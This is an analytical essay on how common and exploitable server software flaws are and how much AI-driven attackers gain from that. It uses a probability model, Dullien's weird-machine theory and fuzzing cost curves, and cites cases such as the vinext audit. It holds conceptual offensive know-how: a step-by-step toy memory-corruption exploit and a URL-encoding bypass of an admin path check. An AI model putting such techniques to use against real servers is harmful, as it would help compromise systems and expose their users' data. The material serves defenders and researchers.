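# Software flaws in deployed servers and how far they limit or enable AI-driven cyberattacks

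## What an attacker needs from a server

A server is a computer, or a program on a computer, that waits for requests from other machines and answers them. Websites, email, payments and most phone apps depend on servers. A server is a natural target because it has to accept messages from strangers. An attacker usually wants to make the server do something its owner forbids, such as hand over customer records or run the attacker's programs. One common way to do this is to exploit a flaw in the server's software.

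For decades, people found such flaws and wrote the programs to use them. AI models now do part of this work, and so do AI agents, which are models that run tools in a loop to pursue a goal. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), a summary of the yearly breach report by the US telecoms company Verizon, describes attackers using both to write malicious programs, run well-documented techniques at larger scale and get help with fraudulent messages. How far this can go depends partly on the software under attack, because a cheap, fast way to search for flaws helps attackers much more when usable flaws are common than when they are rare.

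### How a request passes through a server

When someone opens the website of a small online bookshop, their browser sends a request over the internet to a program called a web server. The best-known web servers are nginx and Apache. MDN's *What is a web server?* explains that the server checks whether the requested address matches a stored file and, if it does, sends the file back. This is enough to deliver the picture of a book's cover.

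A shopping basket is different for every visitor, so the web server can't send a stored file. Instead, it passes the request to other software. *Web server*, from the engineers' association IEEE, describes this arrangement. The bookshop's own code, called the application, works out what to show. It runs inside a language runtime, a program that executes code written in a particular language, such as PHP. The application gets titles and prices from a database, fills in a page template and sends the finished page back through the web server. The operating system, often Linux, runs beneath all this software. It handles the network connection, allocates memory and controls which programs may open which files.

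A flaw can be in any of these layers, and the number of machines that share it depends largely on the layer. A mistake in the bookshop's own code affects one shop, while a mistake in nginx could affect millions of computers. Netcraft's *July 2026 Web Server Survey* (2026) counted 14.8 million web-facing computers, with nginx on 6.5 million of them and Apache on 2.8 million. Those computers carried about 1.5 billion sites, roughly a hundred each, so a reported number of "servers affected" can differ by a factor of a hundred depending on whether it counts computers or sites. PHP is also widespread. In August 2026 it ran on 70.5% of the websites whose programming language W3Techs knew, according to its *Usage statistics of PHP for websites* (2026).

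### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

A *bug* is a mistake in a program. Some bugs are harmless, such as one that makes the bookshop print a price with three decimals. Bugs are common. *A method to assess forgivable vs unforgivable vulnerabilities*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quotes figures from the code-checking service Coverity of 0.76 defects per thousand lines of code in 2014 and 1 in 2019. At the 2019 rate, a program of a million lines has about a thousand defects.

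A *vulnerability*, or flaw for short, is a fault in software or its configuration that lets someone break a security rule. The bookshop has one if a customer can read a stranger's invoice by changing the order number in the page's address. Official definitions vary. The US standards institute NIST lists more than a dozen in its glossary, and one covers any software error that "permits or causes an unintended behavior to occur", which would include the three decimals. The narrower sense is the one that matters for break-ins, although unintended behaviour can help or hinder an attacker even when it breaks no security rule.

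A *misconfiguration* is a weak or wrong setting in software that may itself be sound. UK Government Security's *Domain and vulnerability knowledge base* gives the example of a default password that nobody changed. Vulnerabilities can therefore arise at any point from design to deployment, as noted by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of security flaws.

Public counts miss some of the ways into a server. Most rely on the *CVE*, a public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), insecure default settings should normally count as vulnerabilities, but a well-documented change that an authorised administrator makes to those defaults should not, even if it lets attackers in. So if a bookshop owner switches off a password check, the resulting way in will probably never get a CVE.

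An *exploit* is a working method that uses a vulnerability to make a system do what the attacker wants. An attacker can know about a vulnerability without having an exploit for it. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that someone knows about or uses before a fix exists. For example, a thief might read the bookshop's invoices through a fault that the maker of the shop software has not yet heard about. In November 2024, the NCSC's chief technology officer described the more routine use of zero-days in first intrusions as "the new normal". An *n-day* is a vulnerability that is public and has a fix but remains on machines whose owners have not installed the fix. If the maker releases the fix in March and the bookshop still runs February's version in May, the shop has an n-day.

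The most valuable thing an attacker can get from a server is usually *remote code execution* (RCE), the ability to run their own commands on it over the network. This can happen when a search box passes a visitor's text to the operating system as if it were a command. It can also result from *memory corruption*, a fault that lets input overwrite or misuse a program's working memory. For example, a program might reserve room for a 20-letter name and then copy in 200 letters, overwriting whatever is stored next to it. Often that only crashes the program. To gain control, the attacker generally has to know where things are in memory, and *address randomisation* (ASLR) makes that harder by placing them at unpredictable addresses. According to Help Net Security's *NGINX2Root*, five nginx flaws that the program's owner, F5, patched in 2026 allow RCE only where ASLR is off or the attacker gets round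 it.

### From a flaw to a break-in

A vulnerability does no harm by itself. It takes a capable attacker and a path to the flaw, as IEEE puts it in its account of the term. That requirement breaks down into six steps, each with a probability:

1. The flaw exists in the software (p₁).
2. An attacker finds it, or learns of it from someone who did (p₂).
3. Someone can turn it into an exploit (p₃).
4. The target runs the affected version, with the settings that the flaw needs (p₄).
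5. The exploit works on that particular machine (p₅).
6. Nothing blocks it, such as a firewall, an intermediary server or an administrator who notices in time (p₆).

If N servers run the software and attackers try all of them, the average number of break-ins to expect from the flaw is

**break-ins = N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆**

Each probability is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps have succeeded. For instance, p₅ is the chance that the exploit works on a machine that runs the affected version. The probabilities can therefore be multiplied even where the steps influence each other.

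p₁, p₂ and p₃ depend on the software and the people studying it, so their outcomes are the same for all N servers. If nobody finds the flaw, for example, no server is compromised through it. p₄, p₅ and p₆ vary from machine to machine, partly because servers run different versions of the same software. W3Techs found that 62.5% of PHP sites used version 8, 29.4% version 7 and 8.0% version 5, so a flaw that exists only in version 8 does not affect more than a third of PHP sites.

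All the numbers in this example are invented. Ten million servers run a program that is certain to contain a particular flaw, so p₁ is 1. Attackers have a 10% chance of finding the flaw (p₂) and, if they do, a 50% chance of building an exploit (p₃). Only 1% of the servers, or 100,000, run the right version with the right settings (p₄). The exploit works on a tenth of those, or 10,000 (p₅), and nothing blocks it on a tenth of that group, or 1,000 (p₆). Attackers with a working exploit would therefore break into 1,000 servers. They have a 5% chance of getting that far, so the average number of servers broken into is 50.

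Now let one factor rise tenfold. The table compares better searching with a more reliable exploit.

| Invented example | Starting case | p₂ rises from 10% to 100% | p₅ rises from 10% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that attackers get a working exploit | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Break-ins if they do | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Average number of break-ins | 50 | 500 | 500 |

The averages are the same, but better searching makes an attack of the old size ten times as likely, while a more reliable exploit makes the attack ten times as large and no more likely. Neither p₂ nor p₃ can exceed 100%. Once p₂ reaches that limit, further progress in searching adds nothing for this flaw, and p₃, which started at 50%, can at most double. An AI system that is very good at one step is therefore soon limited by the others.

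When a fix is published, every attacker learns that the flaw exists and often roughly where it is, so p₁ and p₂ jump to 1 and p₃ tends to rise. Meanwhile, p₄ falls slowly as owners update. Help Net Security reports that in Verizon's data the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. The 13,000 organisations in the sample had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as known to have been exploited.

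News reports about a flaw usually lead with its *severity score*, which doesn't measure the whole product. The standard system, CVSS, runs from 0 to 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels scores from 4.0 to 6.9 "medium". The "base" score describes the flaw itself, not the likelihood that a particular server will be attacked. Other parts of CVSS cover current threats and the target's surroundings, but only the organisation that runs the software can fill those in. Rapid7 (2023), a company that sells security tools, notes that this takes time and money that organisations may prefer to spend elsewhere. The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) reported that FIRST, the non-profit body behind CVSS, introduced new labels in version 4.0 to stress that the base score is only one part of the system. A base score near 10 therefore gives little information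 about p₄, and less about what stands in front of a particular server.

### Two claims about AI attackers

Arguments about AI and server security tend to rely on one of two claims. One is that usable flaws are rare enough, or hard enough to use, to hold AI attackers back. The other is that they are so common that attackers can break into most servers with little searching.

Both views can be right, each about a different step. Flaws may be abundant in code and easy for an AI system to find, while exploits that work on real, defended machines stay scarce. Or new flaws might be very hard to find, while n-days remain open on so many neglected servers that attackers hardly need new ones. If an AI system finds a hundred flaws, we learn something about p₂ but little about p₅ or p₆.

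The word "most" also makes the abundance claim more demanding than it looks. One flaw can open most servers only if p₄, p₅ and p₆ are all high; otherwise the attacker needs many flaws. In the invented example, a working exploit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening any given server. If k such exploits succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one opens the server is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^k, which reaches one half at about 7,000 exploits. Assuming independence favors the attacker, because a well-run server with a good filter in front of it probably stops many exploits together, and a neglected one stops few. Additional exploits would therefore often open servers that earlier ones had already opened.

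But an attacker may not need most servers. A criminal who will take any victim profits from breaking into 1,000 servers out of ten million, so the scarcity claim fails for that criminal. A spy who wants one particular ministry's server has only one target (N = 1), and any flaw in any layer of that machine could be a way in. Both claims would fail if AI attackers broke into a great many servers but nowhere near most of them.

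Neither claim covers attackers who need no software flaw, such as those who log in with a stolen password or talk an employee into granting access. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, the first time in the report's 19 years that exploited vulnerabilities have overtaken stolen credentials. Verizon sells security services, but its sample is large, with more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026). The incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025, before the strongest current AI models were released, so they are more useful as a baseline than as a measure of AI's effect.

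More than two thirds of breaches therefore began in another way or have no known starting point. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*, 13% of all breaches began with credential abuse, and 62% involved a "human element", a category that overlaps with the others. In simulated fraud tests, the median success rate of phone and text approaches was 40% higher than that of email. Brokers also sell stolen logins to ransomware gangs. Among ransomware victims whose credentials had previously leaked, half had the leak within 95 days before the attack.

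## How unintended behaviour becomes a way in, and how it gets in the way

Two programming mistakes can look equally bad in the code, yet one lets an attacker take over the server while the other only crashes it. That difference determines p₃, the chance that someone can turn a flaw into an exploit. Exploit writers understood the reason for the difference in practice long before anyone wrote it down as theory.

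### Exploits as programs

*Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) describes an exploit as a program written in the inputs that the target accepts. The program runs on a *weird machine*, which is the set of operations that the target's own code performs once a fault has put the target in a state its developers never planned for.

The idea grew out of attacks that exploited memory corruption. Early exploits carried their own machine instructions and made the program run them. In 1997 an exploit writer known as Solar Designer showed that attackers could instead use code from a standard library the target had already loaded. By 2000 others were chaining several pieces of existing code together. A defence that stopped programs from running instructions delivered as data therefore blocked one technique but left attackers with many others.

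Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* defines this picture formally. A programmer starts with an intended machine, a set of states and rules for moving between them. A basket in the online bookshop, for instance, can be empty, filled or paid for. No such machine exists as hardware, so the programmer writes code that imitates it on a general-purpose computer, which has far more states than the basket. Dullien calls a state of the computer *sane* if it corresponds to a state of the intended machine. *Transitory* states occur partway through a step and always lead to a sane state, whatever input the computer receives, and all other states are *weird*.

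A program can enter a weird state through a coding mistake, a hardware fault or a corrupted file. Some mistakes, such as a PHP flaw that involves running out of memory, matter only in rare conditions. Usually the code has no check for the problem, so the program keeps applying steps meant for sane states, and each step tends to turn one weird state into another. From then on, the attacker's inputs act as instructions. To exploit a flaw, an attacker brings the program into a suitable sane state, moves it into a weird one and steers it until it breaks a security rule.

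### A toy server, state by state

Dullien's example is a server that stores up to 5,000 pairs, each consisting of a password and a secret. Both are 32-bit numbers, so there are about 4.3 billion possible passwords. Anyone who sends a stored password gets the matching secret, and the server then deletes the pair. The security rule is that nobody can do better than guessing. After n requests, an attacker's chance of having obtained someone else's secret must satisfy

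**P(secret obtained) ≤ n / 2³²**

The attacker may also flip one bit of its choice in the server's memory, once. This represents a memory corruption flaw.

Dullien writes two versions of the server. One stores each pair as a record in three neighbouring memory cells, which hold the password, the secret and a *link* (the number of the cell where the next record begins). The server keeps a list of the cells freed by deleted records and reuses them. The attacker stores and withdraws a few pairs so that two of their own records sit just before the victim's, with the first linking to the second. The table starts at the last cell of the attacker's first record.

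| State | Cell 5 | Cell 6 | Cell 7 | Cell 8 | Cell 9 | Cell 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sane, before the flip | link to cell 6 | attacker's password | attacker's secret | link | victim's password | victim's secret |
| Weird, after the flip | link to cell 7 | attacker's password | attacker's secret, now read as a password | link, now read as a secret | victim's password, now read as a link | victim's secret |
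| Weird, after one more request | link to cell 7 | attacker's password | attacker's secret | link | 12 | victim's secret |

The flip changes the link in cell 5 from 6 to 7, so the server reads the next record one cell too far along. The attacker sends the number in cell 7 as if it were a password. It matches, so the server prints cell 8 and deletes the supposed record. When the server deletes a record, it writes the number of the next free cell, here 12, into the record's link field. In this case that field is cell 9, which held the victim's password, so the password becomes 12. The attacker then sends 12 and receives the secret.

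Throughout the attack, the server ran only its ordinary code for finding, printing and deleting records. In the weird state, the delete code replaced an unknown password with a predictable number.

The other version keeps pairs in a plain row of slots, without links, and searches the row from the start every time, which is slower. A flipped bit can alter a stored password, but an attacker who did not know the old password does not know the new one either. A flip can also put a stray number into an empty slot. Depending on which half of the slot it hits, the server either prints a zero when someone sends that number or overwrites the number with the next pair. Both outcomes return the server to a sane state. Dullien also covers the case where a flip leaves two pairs with the same password. He proves that an attacker who cannot flip a bit can get everything that an attacker who can flip one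 gets, using at most 10,000 extra requests, which is negligible next to the 4.3 billion possible passwords.

According to Dullien's lecture slides *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks* (2016), a program is unexploitable only if every weird state that a given attacker can reach resolves to a harmless sane state. Checking this requires an exact security rule, a limit on what the attacker can corrupt, and an account of every weird state within that limit. The proof for the plain row covers one flipped bit but not two. Unexploitability also differs from correctness. No software path in a provably correct program leads to a weird state, but a hardware fault might still cause one that an attacker might be able to use.

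So a fault alone doesn't determine p₃. Both toy servers do the same job and suffer the same corruption, but p₃ is 1 for the first and practically 0 for the second. Dullien expects real servers to resemble the first, because complex code gives the attacker more operations to work with. He considers unexploitable programs the exception if the attacker has enough time to prepare. He also lists cases in which much of the security community wrongly dismissed a flaw as unusable, including flaws in the Apache web server and the mail server Sendmail. But such cases are memorable, and nobody writes up the flaws that really were useless, so the list can't be used to estimate how often experts are wrong.

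### Flaws between components

A weird state can also arise between programs that each work as designed. Suppose the bookshop's web server blocks outsiders from any address that begins with "/admin" and passes everything else to the application. The web server checks the address as it arrived, but the application first converts encoded characters into ordinary letters. An outsider who encodes a letter of "/admin" can then get past the web server's check and open the admin page. Someone reviewing either program alone might find nothing wrong, because each handles the address in a reasonable way.

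*Request smuggling* is a well-known flaw of this kind. Two servers place the boundary between requests at different points, so part of a message can reach the second server without passing the first one's checks. *Vercel — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories* lists a case from March 2026, with a severity score of 9.1, in Next.js, Vercel's framework for building websites.

Bratus and colleagues point out that developers can check whether two programs read every message alike only when the message format is fairly simple. Beyond a certain complexity the problem is undecidable, so no procedure can settle it in every case. They therefore want to rethink Postel's principle, the old internet rule that a program should be strict in what it sends and lenient in what it accepts. Two programs that follow this rule may be lenient in different ways and so read the same message differently.

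An endpoint is an address at which a server answers requests. Some endpoints never appear in the documentation, such as one that a developer added for testing and forgot to remove. The owner can't write an access rule for an endpoint they don't know about.

Accidental behaviour can also become hard to remove. If the bookshop's phone app has always sent slightly malformed addresses and the server has always accepted them, making the server stricter would break the app. The owner may therefore leave the server as it is, even if an attacker can exploit its leniency.

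AI systems may already be finding flaws in how software components interact. IT Brief Asia reported on SvelteSpill, a flaw involving the web framework SvelteKit and the cache on Vercel's hosting platform. A cache stores copies of replies so that a server doesn't have to produce them again. If a logged-in victim opened a malicious link, a public cache could store a private reply. Aikido, a company that sells security tools, says that AI discovered and exploited the flaw from end to end. Because Aikido has a commercial interest, its claim needs independent confirmation.

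### The vinext audit

One engineer used AI to build vinext, Cloudflare's reimplementation of Next.js, in a week for about $1,100. Cloudflare's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* reports more than 1,700 small tests and 380 tests of complete user actions, many taken from Next.js. The post labels vinext experimental and warns that it has not handled meaningful traffic. InfoQ (2026) quotes a sceptic who doubted that any human had read the code in so short a time.

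Hacktron, a company that sells AI-driven security audits, published its examination within days of the announcement. In *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare's vinext*, Pedhapati and Jaiswal report that the tool ran overnight and returned 45 findings. They dropped some false positives and minor issues and validated 24 findings by hand. They list 4 as critical, 7 as high, 8 as medium, 3 as low and 2 as informational, but warn that the AI model often gets severity wrong. One of the two informational findings is a remote code execution flaw, a label that usually suggests high severity, but its severity is negligible.

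The worst flaw mixed up visitors' sessions. The code relied on a function to keep each visitor's data separate. That function was unavailable on Cloudflare's own platform, so the code fell back on a single store shared by all requests. When two people used a site at the same moment, one could receive the other's session. Another flaw was in the cache, which labelled stored replies by address, method and content but not by who made the request, so it could send one customer's profile to the next.

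Both flaws got through the tests because the tests checked intended function, by sending chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. vinext's tests sent one request at a time, so they could never show two visitors' requests interfering with each other. Likewise, a tester could store and retrieve pairs on Dullien's two servers indefinitely without seeing any difference between them. Such tests cover only the cases someone thought of, so they can't show that a security rule holds for every input in every order. Next.js had also received fixes for past vulnerabilities, and a rewrite doesn't inherit those unless a test checks for them.

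The count of 24 comes from Hacktron, a vendor that profits if readers conclude that AI-written code needs AI audits. Vercel's chief executive, posting as rauchg, gave it some support when he announced that his company had found seven flaws in vinext, two of them critical. Vercel competes with Cloudflare, so it too had a motive, but Pedhapati and Jaiswal report that the two searches overlapped and that Cloudflare fixed the issues they had raised. It is therefore fairly certain that vinext had serious flaws, but much less certain how many. The count is also weak evidence about mature servers such as nginx, which people have been trying to break for years.

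Pedhapati and Jaiswal found the search easy. Deciding which findings mattered was harder, because that depends on how each site uses the software. They still wanted a human to make that decision.

### Why an exploit fails on the next machine

Unintended behaviour obstructs attackers too. Dullien (2011) notes that most moves between weird states crash the program. The toy attack worked because the attacker knew which records were adjacent and what number the server would write. If the victim's record had been three cells further along, the same inputs would have damaged something else.

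Real servers differ in many such ways. Two copies of the same version may come from different builds that place code and data at different memory addresses. One nginx installation may include a flawed optional module that another leaves out. A proxy in front of the server may correct a malformed request and remove the part the exploit needed. Differences in version and modules lower p₄, differences in memory layout lower p₅, and proxies and filters lower p₆.

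*Building Diverse Computer Systems* (Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley, 1997) proposed creating such differences on purpose. The researchers changed a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, so that it added a random 8 to 64 bytes of padding to larger memory reservations. A known attack on a Linux printing program then failed because it depended on the exact distance between two places in memory. The programs ran about as fast as before and needed an estimated 10–15% more of one type of memory. However, only eight amounts of padding were possible. Where a single padded reservation matters, an unchanged exploit would still work on about one copy in eight, and an attacker who could keep trying would soon find the right amount. Address randomisation uses the same principle, with far more possible positions.

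### Monoculture and its critics

Forrest and colleagues wanted to keep attackers from reusing one exploit across many machines. An exploit developed on one machine tends to work on thousands of identical ones, so its author can attack them all without repeating the work. If attackers had to tailor every intrusion, only valuable targets would be worth the effort, and their owners could afford stronger protection. Forrest's *Automated and Adaptive Diversity for Improving Computer System Security* cites the Code Red worm, which infected more than 250,000 systems in nine hours through a single flaw.

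Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, applied the argument to Microsoft, whose dominance they considered a security risk. According to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consultancy @Stake after co-writing the report. In 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble the layout of its code, which Geer took as vindication.

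vinext later provided a small example in favour of diversity. In May 2026, researchers disclosed a batch of flaws in Next.js and in React, the library beneath it. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) states that the latest vinext release had none of them, because its architecture differs. Cloudflare also found that its web application firewall, which filters out suspicious requests, could not block several of the flaws. The rewrite had thus introduced new flaws of its own and avoided some of the original's.

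One objection is that modern software distribution restores uniformity. A Linux distributor usually compiles a program once and sends the same package to everyone. A *container* goes further by bundling a program with the libraries it needs, and thousands of companies may run exact copies of one container image. All the copies share any random choices made at compile time, but choices made each time a program starts, such as address randomisation, still vary. In *E unibus pluram*, Franz proposed an app store that would compile a unique version for every download. This would keep the diversity, but uniform copies are easier to test and repair, and Forrest and colleagues themselves list such advantages. They also warn that random variation can break legitimate programs that depend on accidental behaviour.

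Many flaws also have nothing to do with memory layout. vinext's cache would have sent out the wrong profile no matter how the compiler had arranged the code. Forrest and colleagues accept this limit, since many holes break none of the programming language's rules. Random layouts protect much less in web applications, where such logic flaws are common, than they do against memory corruption.

The objection that matters most for AI attackers is that AI could reduce the cost of adapting an exploit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million servers run the same program, each is worth $1 to a criminal, and an exploit costs $50,000 to build. If the servers are identical, the attack brings in $1 million. If they are instead split into 100 variants of 10,000 servers each, and each adaptation costs $20,000, the criminal spends $50,000 to earn $10,000 from the first variant and $20,000 to earn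 $10,000 from each of the others, losing money on every one. If an AI agent cuts the cost of an adaptation to $500, the criminal spends about $100,000 in total to earn $1 million from all 100 variants.

Dullien gives reasons to think attackers can adapt with little effort. Different versions of a program often produce similar weird machines, so human attackers already build libraries of reusable parts for targets they attack often. A defence that blocks one technique may delay them only once. Randomisation is also much less effective when the attacker can read the target's memory. In the toy attack, the server's first reply was a link, which is the kind of address that can reveal a hidden memory layout.

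An agent could in principle do this work for each target by identifying the version, trying an input, studying the response and revising the exploit. Finding out how well current models do this requires tests with defences such as address randomisation switched on. On a live server, though, the agent often has to learn from failures that the server's owner can see. A wrong guess may crash the program, fill a log with errors or prompt an administrator to look. What a program does after its memory has been corrupted therefore matters. Dullien prefers defences that detect corruption and stop the program quickly, because they work regardless of how the attacker wrote the exploit. However, an attacker who can't get in may still be able to take the server offline by triggering such a defence.

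## How many undiscovered flaws there are, and what finding them costs

An AI agent that can adapt an exploit to every machine it encounters still needs a flaw to exploit. Its chance of finding one, p₂, depends on how many undiscovered flaws the software contains and how much work it takes to find the next one. Security researchers argued about both questions long before AI models could search code.

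### Sparse or dense

The security writer Bruce Schneier asked whether vulnerabilities are "sparse" or "dense". Fixing five flaws in a web server halves an attacker's options if the server has ten, but makes no noticeable difference to the attacker if it has a hundred thousand.

Geer, the critic of Microsoft's dominance, proposed that the US government outbid all other buyers of flaws and publish the ones it bought so that developers could fix them. The plan can work only if sellers eventually run out of flaws to sell, and Geer believed flaws were "scarce enough" for someone to corner the market. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) quotes him alongside Schneier, who takes the more cautious view that flaws are plentiful but unevenly spread, so good practice can remove many of the easy ones.

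Robert Graham replied to Schneier in 2016 on his blog, Errata Security, arguing that flaws are sparse but spread across a vast amount of code. Researchers can study Chrome, or the encryption library OpenSSL, so thoroughly that new flaws there become rare, while programmers everywhere else add flaws faster than anyone removes them. As evidence of scarcity, Graham noted that fifteen years earlier Windows flaws had been so common that the US National Security Agency didn't pay for them, whereas by 2016 an iPhone flaw could earn its finder $1 million. Prices also depend on how badly buyers want a flaw, so they are only a rough guide to scarcity.

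Perhaps only two people have ever read the online bookshop's own code, so an attacker targeting just that shop would probably find a flaw in it sooner than in nginx or Linux. To break into a million servers, an attacker has to search the software they share, which is usually what others have searched most heavily.

Counts of flaws per line of code don't settle the dispute, because people count different things. A reader of Graham's post cited an Air Force scan of three million lines that flagged one critical vulnerability for every 70 lines. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) counted reported vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system. It found at most 0.033 per thousand lines of code added or changed in each version, less than 1/400 of the Air Force rate. The Air Force scan counted automatic warnings, many of which may be false, while the OpenBSD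 count omits flaws not yet reported.

### Why there may always be another

Spring argues that the supply of undiscovered flaws never runs out. He starts from Rice's theorem, which proves that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Some programs break a given security rule and others never do, so no tool can find every flaw in every program.

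He reaches the same conclusion from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. A method that marks each of a program's states as secure or insecure can't exist either, because it would need a complete list of those states, and anyone with that list would know whether the program stops.

Defenders can't in practice check every state a program could be in, even though a computer's limited memory makes the number of states finite. Spring calculates that for a program that may use 3.5 gigabytes of memory, this number has more than eight billion digits. Cryptographers consider a search through 10⁷⁷ possibilities hopeless. Program verification, which proves statements about whole groups of states at once, greatly reduces the number to check but leaves far more than 10⁷⁷. A server also keeps receiving new input from the internet,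 so its own memory doesn't limit what it may have to process.

Spring concludes more than the argument establishes. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but someone may still be able to prove that a particular program is free of a particular kind of flaw. Dullien did so for his plain row of password slots, and Spring himself mentions that Microsoft verified the code that reads network messages in one Windows component. A huge number of bad states also doesn't imply many flaws, because a single coding mistake can produce billions of bad states. Spring's conclusion is still plausible for something as complicated as a whole web server, but mainly because people keep finding flaws in large programs decades after release.

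If Spring is right, Geer's buyer can never exhaust the supply of flaws. Supply hardly responds to price, and if some hunters give up, the price of a new flaw rises until someone starts looking again. But Spring doesn't settle whether defenders can make the next flaw cost more to find than it is worth to an attacker, which is possible even if the supply is endless. That depends on how fast the cost rises as a search goes on.

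### A model of search

Suppose someone searches a program in a series of *trials*. A trial could be one generated input, one hour of a person's time or one run of an AI agent. Each flaw i has its own probability of turning up in a single trial, called qᵢ here to keep it apart from the six probabilities p₁ to p₆. All n trials miss the flaw with probability (1 − qᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected number of flaws found after n trials is

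**F(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − qᵢ)ⁿ]**

with the sum running over all flaws in the program. Each term is the p₂ of one flaw for an attacker who can afford n trials.

A hypothetical program has ten flaws at q = 0.1, ten at 0.01, ten at 0.001, and so on without end. The table gives the expected number found at each level.

| Trials | Found at q = 0.1 | Found at q = 0.01 | Found at q = 0.001 | Found at all rarer levels | Total |
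|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 17.4 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 7.4 | 37.4 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of trials yields about ten more flaws. If a trial costs $1, going from 100 trials to 1,000 costs $900, or about $90 per additional flaw. The next ten flaws cost about $900 each, and the ten after that about $9,000 each. This program has infinitely many flaws, as Spring would expect, but a searcher with a fixed budget soon can't afford to find many more.

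The result depends on assuming that every level holds the same number of flaws. If the harder levels held fewer, the search would eventually stop finding new ones. If each level held ten times as many flaws as the one before, the search would keep finding new ones at a nearly steady rate, because the larger number of flaws would offset the difficulty of finding each one. Whether flaws are sparse or dense therefore depends partly on how many hard-to-find flaws there are for each easy one.

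The average cost of finding a flaw gives little information about the cost of finding the next one, because easy flaws keep the average low even when the next new flaw would cost thousands of dollars. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cuts Vulnerability Discovery from Nine Months to 90 Hours* reports an average of $2.58 per initial finding for an AI search by Forescout, a company that sells security tools.

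### The exponential cost of fuzzing

The best measurements of how the computing power needed to find flaws grows come from *fuzzing*, feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) used more than four years of processor time to fuzz almost 300 open-source programs with two popular tools. Each doubling of the number of machines added a roughly constant number of new flaws. In one test on 25 programs that each contained a known vulnerability, a straight line fitted to the number of doublings explained about 97% of the variation in how many extra vulnerabilities the fuzzer found.

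Finding the same flaws again was much easier, as twice as many machines found them in half the time. Both results follow from the formula. Doubling the machines and halving the time leaves n unchanged, so the search finds the same easy flaws. Reaching flaws at the next level requires a tenfold increase in n.

In a hypothetical example from Böhme and Falk, Google has stopped finding new flaws with 25,000 machines. It then uses 2.5 million machines for a month, and finds and fixes five more critical flaws. After that, an attacker running the same fuzzer for a month would need 250 million machines to find at most five more.

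Böhme and Falk calculated these numbers from recorded fuzzing runs instead of adding physical machines. They divided the time stamps, so that an hour on one machine counted as a minute on sixty. This ignores the work of coordinating the machines, and they note that real costs would be higher. The tests with known vulnerabilities also turned up only a handful of extra flaws per run. Other fuzzing research fits the pattern, however. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which the amount of code fuzzers reached grew roughly with the logarithm of time.

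On this curve, whoever searches first has the advantage, as long as both sides use the same tool. Suppose the developers of the invented program run 1,000 trials and fix everything they find. An attacker who then runs 100 trials should expect to find about half a flaw, one who runs 1,000 about three, and one who runs 10,000 about ten. But a spy needs only one flaw, so a spy who runs 1,000 trials will probably still find enough.

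### What a new method changes

If a better tool multiplies every qᵢ by ten, 100 trials find roughly what 1,000 found before. In the invented program, that means ten extra flaws on the same budget. Cutting the price of a trial by 90% has the same effect. The curve shifts but keeps its shape, so the next ten flaws again cost ten times as much. A tool that improved tenfold every year would keep finding about ten new flaws a year on the same budget.

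A new method matters more if it finds flaws that the old one would almost never find. The flaw in vinext's cache caused no crash, so a fuzzer would have missed it no matter how many machines it ran on, but an AI model that reads the code may find it. Suppose that for each of ten such flaws, the chance q of finding it in one trial is 0.000001 for the fuzzer and 0.01 for the model. The model should find about six of them in 100 trials, while the fuzzer would need about a million trials to find as many.

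Some evidence suggests that AI searches find different flaws than fuzzing does. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, sorted its AI system's findings by type. Only 1,121 of them, or 8%, were types that fuzzing is well suited to finding. Many of the rest were logic flaws, such as missing access checks. This evidence is limited because Palo Alto Networks sells security products and because the mix of flaws depends on which programs the system searched. If earlier fuzzing had already removed most memory flaws from those programs, even an AI system equally good at finding every type would report mostly other types.

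In a smaller case, Forescout's AI tools found four new flaws in the network software OpenNDS, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*. Forescout's researchers had missed one of them when they analysed the same code by hand. This doesn't show that the AI tools were better overall, since the magazine doesn't report which flaws the researchers found that the tools missed.

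Using several different fuzzers can therefore find more than running one for longer. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* predicts that twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more useful bugs than one running for a year, although the machine time is the same. Each fuzzer has its own set of qᵢ, so one may easily find a flaw that another almost never finds.

For the same reason, a new method can cancel part of the defender's head start. The 1,000 trials in the invented program removed the flaws that the old tool could find easily. The flaws that only the new tool can find easily all remain, and whoever uses it first, attacker or defender, will find them in relatively few trials.

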